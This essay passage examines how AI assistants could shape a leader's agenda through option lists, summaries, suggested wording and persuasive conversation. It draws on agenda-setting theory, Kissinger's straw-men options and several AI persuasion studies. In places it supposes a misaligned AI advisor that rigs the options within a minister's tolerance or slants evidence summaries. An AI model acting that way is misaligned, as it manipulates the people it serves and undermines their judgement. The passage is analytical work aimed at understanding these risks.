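Leaders sometimes disclose that they have consulted AI, as Lee and Tuberville did, but their staff have less reason to. In 2026 a Downing Street speechwriter used ChatGPT on an evening train from London to make a speech by Prime Minister Andy Burnham more emotive. ChatGPT recommended a passage about the working men's clubs and choirs that communities lost as industry declined. According to HeadTopics, the public learned of this because the Mail on Sunday photographed the aide at work. In the United States, text generated by Anthropic's Claude appeared by mistake in a summary accompanying an amendment to a defence bill. Anna Paulina Luna, the member of Congress responsible, defended her staff's use of AI.

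Neither case is very significant, since a speechwriter who asks for more feeling in a paragraph already knows what the speech is about. But the cases came to light through a photographer and a slip, which are more likely to expose a careless aide than a careful one. Known cases therefore probably understate how common the practice is, and they provide almost no evidence of how often a model has changed a list of options.

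One American episode went further, if the reports are accurate. According to Truthout, AI produced a report that wrongly described the cargo of a ship from China as parts for nuclear bombs, and the American military planned to board the ship because of it. Truthout, a fierce critic of the Trump administration, writes that the plan nearly started a war. The Korea Times is more restrained and refers to an AI-assisted intelligence error involving a Chinese vessel. Even the restrained version concerns the first of the five steps, because software helped to raise a matter that did not exist and officers had to consider it.

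### Assistants that start the conversation

Trump and Lee put their own questions to a chatbot, and British officials chose which documents to give Redbox. Once a user connects a proactive assistant such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse to her accounts, the assistant can act without a new request each time. Software of this kind could produce the imaginary minister's morning list.

An assistant used in this way could have a part in all five steps of agenda-setting. It would also weaken the check that Lee's critics tried to use, which was demanding to know what he had asked. A minister who receives a list she didn't request can show critics only her standing instruction, which would not explain why the dam is missing from the list.

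How much power such assistants have over the agenda in government depends on whether officials connect them to their work, and none of the cases described above involves such a connection. At present, staff use seems most likely to influence the agenda, because it is widespread in the departments that advise ministers and affects summaries and bids before ministers see them. Leaders who question a chatbot themselves attract more attention, but in the two best-documented cases they used it much as petitioners used an oracle. Trump asked about an operation his officials had long been planning, and Lee asked about a policy he had already adopted.

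The case for staff use is based more on the software's place in officials' work than on any known change to a minister's agenda. Kendall can use the People Survey to find out how many of her officials save an hour a week. To learn how AI affects her agenda, she would need to know how many of her papers a model had summarised and what each summary left out.

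## How the choice of options can decide an outcome

An advisor can change a leader's decision by choosing which options she sees, even if her preferences stay the same and she is told nothing false. Suppose the minister's department spends 20 million a year on the old dam. If she saw every possible budget side by side, she would pick 50 million. Her assistant gives her only two options, spending 79 million or carrying on as before. She likes neither, but she approves the 79 million because it is 29 million away from her preferred budget, while the current budget is 30 million away.

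### A proposal to take or leave

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far an advisor can shift an outcome by choosing the options. They studied American school budgets, which many districts put to a local vote. In these referendums one body, the agenda setter, has a monopoly on proposals. Voters must accept its budget or live with a fall-back that the law fixes in advance, which may be last year's budget or nothing at all. The standard theory had assumed that rival candidates would compete for votes, and so predicted that spending would settle at the level the median voter liked best. The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model wants to spend as much as possible. They note that a school superintendent might sincerely want this, believing that the service matters to the community's welfare.

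Their model has many voters. For a single leader who judges options only by their distance from her ideal, the result fits on one line. Call the status quo *q*, the leader's ideal *L* and the advisor's ideal *a*, and suppose that *q* is the lowest of the three and *a* the highest. The advisor's best proposal *p* is then

*p* = min(*a*, 2*L* − *q*)

The term 2*L* − *q* is the mirror image of the status quo on the far side of the leader's ideal. She finds a proposal at that point exactly as bad as doing nothing. Take a scale from 0 to 100, with the status quo at 20, the leader's ideal at 50 and the advisor's ideal at 90. The mirror image is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80. The leader would turn down 90, so the advisor proposes just under 80 and she accepts. The result is almost 30 points from her ideal, barely closer than the status quo, while the advisor has cut the distance from its own ideal from 70 points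 to about 10. An advisor with a more moderate ideal of 65 would propose 65 and get it.

A worse status quo lets the advisor win approval for a larger budget. If the dam budget already stood at 40, the limit would be 60. If it stood at 10, the limit would be 90 and the advisor could have everything it wanted. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. A minister with a cracked dam is in the same position as those voters, because rejecting the proposal would leave her with the cracked dam.

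A bill then before Congress would have required federal agencies to justify their programmes from zero at least every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could increase spending on any programme Congress was unwilling to lose, particularly if the reviews overwhelmed congressional committees and they stopped looking closely.

Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test, which they were still preparing when they published. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain sum without a vote, based on their spending in 1916 plus 6 per cent a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 therefore faced a worse fall-back for reasons that had little to do with their current needs, and the model predicts that they should now spend more. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (also 1978) reported that setting the agenda could be enough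 to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, but left open how wide the range was.

### The same scale with an oracle

Suppose a petitioner writes the alternatives himself, as the Athenians did over the sacred land, and asks an oracle to choose. His ideal is also 50, and he writes down 40 and 60. A priestess who favours 90 will find 60 the better of the two, and that answer leaves him 10 points from his ideal. This is only about a third as far as the minister's advisor moves the outcome, even though the priestess makes the final choice and the advisor does not.

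The petitioner's list of options protects him. He loses that protection if he instead asks what it would be best to do, as Poseidonius of Halicarnassus did, and obeys whatever he hears. The priestess can then answer 90, which leaves him 40 points from his ideal. No advisor could have moved him that far, because a leader who is only taking advice can still refuse it.

If nobody raises the matter, the budget stays at 20. An advisor whose ideal budget is 90 would always raise it, but one whose ideal is 10 would stay silent, because every budget the leader prefers to 20 is even further from 10.

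| What happens | Result | Distance from an ideal of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader sees every option | 50 | 0 |
| A petitioner offers 40 and 60 to an oracle that favours 90 | 60 | 10 |
| An advisor that favours 90 makes the only proposal | just under 80 | almost 30 |
| Nobody raises the matter | 20 | 30 |
| A petitioner asks an open question and obeys an oracle that favours 90 | 90 | 40 |

### What the model assumes

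Above all, the model assumes that the leader adds no options of her own. If the minister writes "why not 50?" in the margin and her officials can carry it out, the advisor loses that power. A rival advisor would protect her nearly as well. Suppose the first advisor proposes 79, and a second, who wants to spend nothing on the dam, responds with 22, which she prefers. The first then offers 77, the second 24, and the offers approach 50. Romer and Rosenthal compare the setter to a firm that keeps competitors out of its market. They asked how much power the setter would keep if others could compete for its place, but left the question for later work.

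The advisor must also know what the leader wants. If her ideal were 45, her limit would be 70. She would reject the 79 and the budget would stay at 20, so an advisor unsure of her preferences would have reason to ask for less. The decision must also happen only once. Voters in a single referendum cannot hold out for a better offer, but a minister can send a paper back.

In the model, the setter cannot change the status quo. An advisor in an office usually can't either, but it may be the one describing the status quo to the minister. If she believes her present policy is worth 10 when it is really worth 20, she will accept anything up to 90.

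A single number describes most decisions only crudely. A minister deciding whether to lower the water or move a village, for example, is choosing between different kinds of action rather than amounts of one thing. The figure of 79 also depends on the advisor working out the leader's limit and aiming just inside it. A misaligned AI advisor might do that if it understood her well enough. A model that only tends to leave out certain options would also distort her decisions, but it wouldn't steer them all in one direction.

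### Kissinger's three options

Henry Kissinger, who became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, thought that government departments routinely treated presidents in a similar way. Departments, he wrote, develop the policy they prefer rather than a range of choices. When forced to offer options, he wrote, they put up "two absurd alternatives as straw men" and usually place the preferred one in the middle, so a president who knew nothing could satisfy them by always picking the second option of three.

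The passage is in *Crisis and Confrontation*, part of the last instalment of excerpts from Kissinger's memoir *White House Years* that TIME ran before the book came out. The passage does not contain the three choices listed in a funnier version that people often quote: nuclear war, the present policy and surrender.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model the straw men would make no difference, because the leader would reject them and choose between the real proposal and the status quo. Departments presumably include them because a list of three options gives the impression that somebody has searched, which makes a president less likely to ask for a fourth. Kissinger also described a process without straw men. He thought the danger under President Eisenhower was that procedure left the president to approve or reject a single recommendation, with nothing else to put into effect if he rejected it. General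 Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary, later said that the public had never fully understood how Eisenhower's system worked.

Kissinger was already complaining of "extreme alternatives as straw men to the one course of action being urged" in a memorandum he sent to Nixon on 27 December 1968, before either had taken office. The early date matters because a memoir can improve on what its author thought at the time. The memorandum appears in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*, a volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's official documentary record. The words may not have been Kissinger's own. According to an editors' note, Roger Morris, who served on the National Security Council staff, credited a colleague, Morton Halperin, with drafting the plan in the memorandum.

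Kissinger also stood to gain from the complaint. His remedy was a review group, which he would chair, that would normally read papers before they reached the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The group would check whether a matter deserved the council's attention and whether the paper included all the relevant alternatives and presented the facts accurately. Kissinger would also set the council's agenda, at Nixon's direction and in consultation with the secretary of state. The State Department objected. Thirty years later, in a discussion published as the National Security Council Project's *The Nixon Administration National Security Council* (1999), Goodpaster, who had advised on the design, said that the dispute was really about who controlled the agenda and chaired the main committees, and that Nixon overruled the department.

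So, to stop departments from rigging the options, the system gave one adviser the power to decide which options were complete. According to a summary of Halperin's views at the same discussion, the system gave Nixon real choices for the first nine to twelve months and then broke down. Halperin had helped to design it and left in September 1969, so he may have judged the early period generously.

The Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War offers better evidence for the complaint itself. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c* covers November 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson asked a working group to reexamine policy. The group began with three options. Option A continued the existing operations, with reprisals for attacks on American forces. Option B added sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Option C was a smaller campaign meant to bring the North to negotiate. Over the month, A came to include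 some low-level pressure on the North, B kept negotiations in name only, and C became harsher until it resembled the original B.

By the time the paper reached Johnson's senior advisers, every option included military pressure on the North, and none offered a realistic way to begin negotiations soon. The group had dropped withdrawal with almost no discussion. It had sketched two fallback positions that would have limited the American commitment, but never developed them, and the representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected to including fallback objectives in the paper. The history concludes that the process had the effect of "precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options". On 1 December Johnson approved the first phase of the recommended plan, and the second in principle.

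In Kissinger's description, the extreme options frame the preferred choice, but here they were dropped from the list. It is also less clear that the advisers set Johnson's agenda. He was already committed to a non-communist South Vietnam, and according to the history, the White House was probably giving the group some guidance. If so, the list was narrow partly because his staff had guessed, or knew, what he did not want to read.

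### Lists that language models write

A president can often tell why a department has left out an option. The army, for example, prefers options that use the army. The reasons are harder to see when a language model writes the list, but researchers can at least count the options it omits.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which brands language models leave out when they recommend products. A shop or online catalogue has a fixed stock, but a language model produces a new list for each request, which the researchers call a generated set. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands of each of five products: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They repeated each request 40 times per model, without web search, and collected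 1,200 lists. They then compared these lists with a set of competing brands, drawn largely from market data, to see which were missing.

Several well-known brands never appeared, including Braun and Philips for coffee makers, Craftsman for drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. Each list had room for only five names, and every list of drills had the same five, whichever company's model wrote it: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi.

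The researchers then wrote a hundred requests that each described a buyer. In one, a teacher who takes students on field trips wanted a waterproof jacket that was tough, affordable and "practical, not trendy". They sent every request twice to each model, which gave another 1,200 lists, 240 for each product. Craftsman now appeared in 35.4 per cent of the drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4 per cent of the jacket lists. Finally, they used language from the brands' own marketing, which an ordinary shopper would be unlikely to produce. Craftsman's share rose to 81.3 per cent and L.L.Bean's to 88.5 per cent.

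The models could therefore produce both names, but they did so reliably only for someone who could almost have named the brand already. This would be a serious weakness in an advisor's list of options, because a minister who has never heard of lowering the water level is unlikely to describe her problem in terms that would bring it up.

Nobody seems to have intended these omissions. Consumers' familiarity with a brand did not consistently explain them. Google search volume was the best predictor of how prominently a brand appeared, though Malthouse and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Leaving out L.L.Bean is not necessarily a mistake, because there may be five better jackets. The researchers picked Craftsman and L.L.Bean for the follow-up because the first lists had omitted them, so these figures illustrate the effect but do not measure how common it is. Nobody bought anything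 in the study, so it does not show whether the lists changed any purchases.

### Options a leader would have missed

An AI advisor can also add options to a list. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, added options can help but not harm a leader who judges every option correctly, because she can ignore them. An honest assistant that offered 50 alongside the 79 would spare the minister the whole loss.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, offer some evidence that models can do this. They assembled 307 two-option dilemmas, about half from film plots and half from situations an AI system might face. To each they added a compromise, which kept an important aim from each side, and a reframed option, which changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the first two options ignored. People with graduate training wrote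 the additions for 164 dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rest, which the researchers then filtered.

Five people judged each dilemma. This experiment and a two-option version had 31 participants in total, aged 19 to 34. The judges' combined choice was an option missing from the original list in 60.4 per cent of dilemmas when humans had written the added options, and in 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. The preference for added options is real but modest, because two of the four options were additions and people choosing at random would have picked one half the time.

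Choi and colleagues also had 15 language models choose. On average, the models picked an added option 41.0 per cent of the time when humans had written it and 82.0 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. The human-written and model-written options were added to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, but human choosers showed hardly any gap on the same material. If that pattern held in an office where one model drafts options and another shortens the list, the second model could cut staff proposals before the minister saw them.

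In a separate comparison, evaluators compared options that humans and three models had added to the same dilemmas. The human-written compromises won 29.3 per cent of their match-ups overall, against 57 or 58 per cent for each model. For reframed options, the human figure was 23.7 per cent and GPT-5's was 67.7. The models' lead was smaller on whether a reframed option would work in practice: GPT-5 scored 43.8 per cent, almost the same as the humans' 43.0, and Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model, did worse than the humans. The human writers were not specialists in the problems they were given and had a target of at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, so specialists with more time might do much better.

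Neither study involved officials, policy papers or a decision with consequences. Malthouse and colleagues measured lists that nobody used, and the participants in Choi and colleagues' experiment had no departments to consult and did not have to defend their choices afterwards. The studies cannot show how often an AI advisor leaves a serious option off a minister's list, or whether the minister would notice.

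The two studies suggest that the request affects which options a model offers. Malthouse and colleagues asked models for brands in a category and kept getting the same names. Choi and colleagues told models to propose something that neither existing option contained, and evaluators generally preferred the models' additions to the human ones. Shopping and moral dilemmas are very different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Jordan Urban's view that models give standard answers unless the user pushes them.

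A minister who asks "what else could we do?" can therefore weaken the assumption that gives the advisor its power. The question works best if someone who didn't write the first list answers it, since an advisor that deliberately left out 50 could respond with 85 and 95. Nixon's departments could supply competing proposals because their interests conflicted. Models from different companies may be a less useful source of alternatives than they appear, since all six models gave Malthouse and colleagues the same five brands of drill.

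## How summaries and suggested wording shift judgement

Even when the minister can see every option, she has to judge which would work, often from only a summary. A summary can mislead her even if every sentence in it is true, because she is likely to assume that the findings it leaves out resemble the ones it includes.

### Four findings out of ten

Her engineers propose to seal the crack in the dam with cement. Ten trials at other dams have tested the method, and four found that it works while six found that it doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the trials as independent and equally strong, so that each favourable result doubles the odds that sealing works and each unfavourable one halves them. If the minister starts from even odds and reads all ten, her odds become

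2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4

That is one to four, or a 20 per cent chance that sealing works.

Her assistant instead gives her a summary of four trials, three favourable and one unfavourable, and describes each accurately. If she takes these as a fair sample, her odds become 2³ × 1/2 = 4, or an 80 per cent chance that sealing works. The unfavourable trial may even make the summary more convincing, because reporting a failure looks honest.

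A balanced summary would also have misled her, because two successes and two failures cancel out and leave her at 50 per cent. The full file has two more failures than successes, which brings her to 20 per cent. For a summary of four trials to do the same, it would need one success and three failures.

The lopsided summary does not prove that anything is wrong with the assistant, since picking four of the ten trials at random would give three favourable and one unfavourable about one time in nine.

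### Discounting a summary

Now suppose the minister suspects the assistant of slanting its summary by showing three favourable trials and one unfavourable whenever the file contains enough of each. She can then infer from the summary only that the file held at least three favourable trials and at least one unfavourable. How much this should change her view depends on the size of the file.

In this example, a trial is favourable two times in three if sealing works and one time in three if it doesn't, so a favourable result doubles the odds that sealing works. These figures also determine how often a slanted assistant could write this summary from a file of a given size.

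| Trials in the file | Summary possible if sealing works | Summary possible if it doesn't | What the minister should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% of the time | 10% | 80% |
| 6 | 81% | 32% | 72% |
| 10 | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98% | 50% |

If only four trials exist, the assistant had nothing to leave out, and she is right to be 80 per cent confident that sealing works. With twenty, almost any file would contain three favourable trials whether or not sealing works, so the summary gives her no evidence. With ten, she should be 58 per cent confident, which is still far above the 20 per cent she would have reached from the whole file. Being suspicious of the summary can reduce her unwarranted confidence, but she still won't know what the missing trials found.

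Mistaken suspicion also harms her judgement. If the assistant chose at random, she should conclude 80 per cent from those four trials, and she loses information by marking that figure down. If she thinks a random choice and a slanted one equally likely, her estimate should be 63 per cent. This is closer to the suspicious figure because a slanted assistant would produce this summary much more often than a fair one.

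To make any of these corrections, she has to know how many trials there were and how the assistant chose among them, and the summary includes neither. One extra sentence, saying that ten trials exist and four were favourable, would be enough for her to reach 20 per cent. In real files, though, some findings are stronger than others, and six reports may all use the same measurements. A good summary has to drop weak and repeated findings, so she can't treat every omission as bias.

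### What AI summaries change

British officials already use models to summarise ministers' briefings, but most measurements of what such summaries change come from news and shopping. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronic goods. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86 per cent of cases.

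Nearly all the changes in the interviews were to or from neutral. Depending on the model, 7 to 9 per cent of the summaries turned a neutral interview negative, and 9 to 13 per cent turned a negative one neutral. Complete reversals came to less than 1 per cent. Mistakes by the labelling model probably account for some of the changes. The models that wrote the summaries were small or are now old, so a minister's AI assistant today may well do better.

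Alessa and colleagues also compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source. In about 6 per cent of cases, the summary matched the beginning markedly better than the middle. Writers often put the most important material first, so this emphasis may be appropriate. But the minister could miss the crack if the engineer described it on page twenty. One remedy that worked well was to split the text into three parts, summarise each separately and give each about a third of the final length.

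The same project tested whether altered summaries affect readers by having seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, readers of the summaries were willing to buy in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60 per cent more likely. One summary described a headlamp as bright and perfect for camping, which could have been accurate, but left out the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port.

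MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers had looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews positive. The 32-point effect therefore comes from badly distorted summaries, and ordinary ones would presumably have less effect.

AI summaries are harder to correct for because they don't all lean the same way. In the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the website of the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that AI summaries of hotel reviews made hotels sound better than the reviews did. The inflation was greatest for low-rated hotels and those with few reviews. If summaries of policy proposals had the same bias, the worst proposals would gain the most, but evidence about hotels is not enough for a minister to assume that they do.

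The study closest to a policy question is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). It used imitation search pages about four disputed health issues, shown to 2,004 people. Some pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and some had none. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the issue. Many ministers also know little about the issues they face in their first month.

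Support for actual policies was harder to shift. Summaries of harms reduced it by nearly as much as they changed attitudes, while summaries of benefits had no detectable effect. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that summaries turn people against a policy more easily than they win them over. Putting the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle had a small effect on attitudes and none on policy support.

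### Words supplied to the writer

A model can also affect judgement before a briefing reaches the minister, by suggesting words to the aide who writes it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

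Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

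In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The suggestions appeared as people typed, about 24 words at a time, and they could accept one by pressing a key. A third group had no suggestions but read a list of the model's arguments before starting.

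Afterwards, the group with suggestions stood nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided group, on a five-point scale. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, 1 on that scale meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes. The suggestions moved people more than the list did, so new information cannot explain the whole effect. Attitudes also shifted among the people who saw suggestions but accepted none of them, about 30 per cent of those shown suggestions.

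The second experiment used the newer GPT-4 and measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants some weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News, when a participant typed "In my view", the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the American constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. As in the first experiment, writers who saw biased suggestions moved towards the model's side, while the unaided group did not.

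The researchers warned some participants in advance that the suggestions would be biased and told others immediately after they wrote. Neither approach reduced the shift. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

One possible reason the warnings failed is that they tell people the arguments they see are one-sided without supplying the missing arguments or showing how much to discount the ones given. This would fit the arithmetic of the ten trials, but the experiments didn't test it. Williams-Ceci lists three other possible explanations. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or been thinking mostly of the model's arguments when they reached the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who see AI suggestions as they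 write spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and extending the suggested ones, which would make the last explanation more likely.

These results may not fully apply to officials. The researchers deliberately made the assistants biased, so the experiments don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are. The researchers also measured opinions soon after participants finished writing, and nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with repetition. An official who has worked on dams for ten years may be harder to sway than someone writing a short essay for a study. On the other hand, writing tools now suggest much more than a phrase. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Naaman as saying that Gmail now proposes whole emails. He told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

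An assistant can also change a writer's conclusion without being told to take a side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. Among those who relied heavily on a language model, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher than among those who had no model. The comparison involved only about seventy people, and another model judged which side each essay took. People who leave most of an essay to a model may also have had weaker opinions to begin with. If the effect is real, an engineer who thinks the dam is unsafe might ask a model to tidy his letter to the minister and end up sending one that presents both sides instead of his conclusion.

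### Suggested questions

Chatbots often end an answer by suggesting a next question. Search engines have done something similar since Google introduced search suggestions in 2004, and the American psychologist Robert Epstein has tested how such suggestions steer what people look up. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, includes a manuscript on five experiments from 2016 and 2017. In the testimony, Epstein also accuses Google of shifting millions of votes. Google denies altering suggestions to favour a candidate, and the experiments cannot settle that dispute because none used Google's search engine.

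In the first experiment, Epstein and his colleagues showed 609 people four suggested searches for each of the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, plus a box for typing their own. When one of the four was the candidate's name followed by "scandal", people chose it 41.6 per cent of the time, about twice what chance would give. The second experiment, with 1,126 people, found that people clicked the same suggestion more often when it was higher in the list. In the fourth, 30 per cent of people typed their own search when they saw two suggestions, but only 16 per cent did when they saw eight. That trend could be due to chance, but if it is real, a longer list of suggestions makes people less likely to word their own question.

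The fifth experiment measured the opinions of 340 Americans who knew little about Australian politics. They had to choose between Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the main candidates for prime minister in 2010. After reading a paragraph about each, most of them saw one candidate's name in an imitation of Google and had to click one of four suggestions below it. A positive suggestion led to results with pages favouring that candidate at the top, and a negative one reversed the order. A comparison group went straight to one-sided results without seeing any suggestions. Everyone then had up to 15 minutes to read.

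| Suggestions shown | Change in the number who would vote for the candidate |
|---|---|
| None, with results favouring the candidate | +39.6% |
| Four positive | +48.9% |
| Four negative | −40.5% |
| Three positive and one negative | −7.5% (within chance) |

Judgements shifted about as much in the group without suggestions as in the group with four positive ones, so the one-sided results seem to account for most of the shift. The suggestions determined which results people read. When three positive suggestions appeared beside one negative suggestion, 45.2 per cent of clicks went to the negative one, and the overall shift disappeared.

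This is good evidence that people often pick a question from a list and that their choice affects what they learn, but it doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere. Participants in the fifth experiment could not type their own searches, and the researchers had arranged for every suggestion to lead to slanted results. The voters also knew almost nothing about the candidates beforehand.

Epstein's main claim is stronger than his figures support. He writes that suggestions could turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10, but he calculates this by adding the shifts in two separate groups. The largest shift in any one group would turn 50 votes out of 100 into about 74.

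None of these experiments used a chatbot's follow-up questions. Unlike a search suggestion, which completes something the user has begun to type, a follow-up question can introduce a subject she hadn't considered. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, asked 937 American adults to question ChatGPT about a public issue. Only 19.1 per cent used any recognised technique for shaping the replies, such as asking for a particular structure or point of view. This suggests that most people leave the form of an answer to the model, though it doesn't show that they would also let the model choose the next question.

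A leader can also narrow the evidence herself through the questions she asks. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports that people revise their beliefs more when their searches are broader. If the minister asks "what are the benefits of sealing the crack?", she will probably read about the four successful trials, however fair her assistant is. A follow-up question such as "where has this failed?" would lead her to the other six.

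### An answer without a file

An oracle had much less opportunity to do any of this. The Pythia had no file of trials from which to pick three successes and a failure. An oracle's answer was usually short, and envoys carried it home to people who knew what they had asked. In the case of the sacred land, officials read the reply aloud to the Athenian assembly. At Sparta the kings kept the texts, so fewer people could check the wording, but the reply was still fixed. An oracle could still mislead with a true sentence, as when Delphi told the exiled Callistratus that he would get the benefit of the laws if he went home.

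Suppose the Athenians had debated all ten trials in the assembly and reached odds of one to four, then asked Apollo, whom they trusted enough for his "yes" to multiply the odds by four. A "yes" would bring them only to even odds, or 50 per cent, because they would be adding his advice to evidence they already had. The assistant's summary also multiplied the minister's odds by four, but it took her from even odds to 80 per cent because she had read it in place of the file.

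If people had trusted the god completely, his "yes" would have outweighed any number of trials. An oracle could therefore move a decision further than a summary can. But people could see that the god's answer had moved them, whereas the minister reading a summary may believe that the evidence persuaded her.

The court scholars of Assyria are a closer precedent. When the astrologer Balasi sent Esarhaddon a selection of bird omens, he was summarising a much larger literature that the king hadn't read. Esarhaddon could check the selection with a second scholar who knew the same texts. The minister can similarly ask someone else to read the engineer's forty pages. But this takes the time that the summary was meant to save, so she can do it for only a few matters, and she will often have to rely on the summaries to choose which ones.

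## What frequent and personal conversation adds

Most of the experiments on summaries and suggested wording measured a single encounter. A minister with an AI assistant uses it many times a day, and it may keep a record of what she says. This could increase its influence in three ways. A conversation may persuade her more than a page of text would, the assistant may tailor its arguments to her, and small effects may add up over hundreds of contacts. The evidence for persuasion in a single conversation is strong. Tailoring has added little in the largest experiments, and hardly anyone has measured whether effects accumulate over a period as long as a minister's time in office.

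### One conversation

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with political advertising. Its first study, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, support was 20.3 percentage points higher among people who talked with a chatbot and 13.5 points higher among people who watched a campaign advertisement.

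The advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, so the comparison was uneven. On the other issue, the minimum wage, the advertisement failed to play, and Chen and colleagues had to adapt a figure for human persuasion from an earlier experiment. A second study, with 6,157 people and newer models, had no human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted people's views most on average in that study and Grok 4 least, so a government that chooses a supplier may also be choosing how persuasive its assistant will be.

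Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well people and AI models persuade through the same chat interface. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

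Much of that lead seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the models were only as persuasive as champion debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. A minister who asks for three lines instead of a page may therefore reduce her assistant's advantage.

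Conversation also persuades people more than a short text does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Talking with a model shifted their views 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Some of the difference may be because a conversation contains more material. As far as the records show, envoys at Delphi seldom had a chance to raise objections and hear Apollo answer them.

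In all these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue. Ordinary advice may have much less effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donations did not differ between the groups. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told a model to raise money for Save the Children, people gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than after talking with professional fundraisers. A misaligned advisor would be more like the fundraising model, because it would have its own aim to promote.

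### Knowing the person

The British experiments also tested tailoring arguments to each person. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model a person's level of agreement with a policy and their reasons for it. In others, they used this information, along with details like age and party, to train the model or to select its most promising replies. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average across the methods, and no method added more than one point. A model with only a basic instruction to persuade moved people by 8.34 points, so tailoring increased the effect by about 5%.

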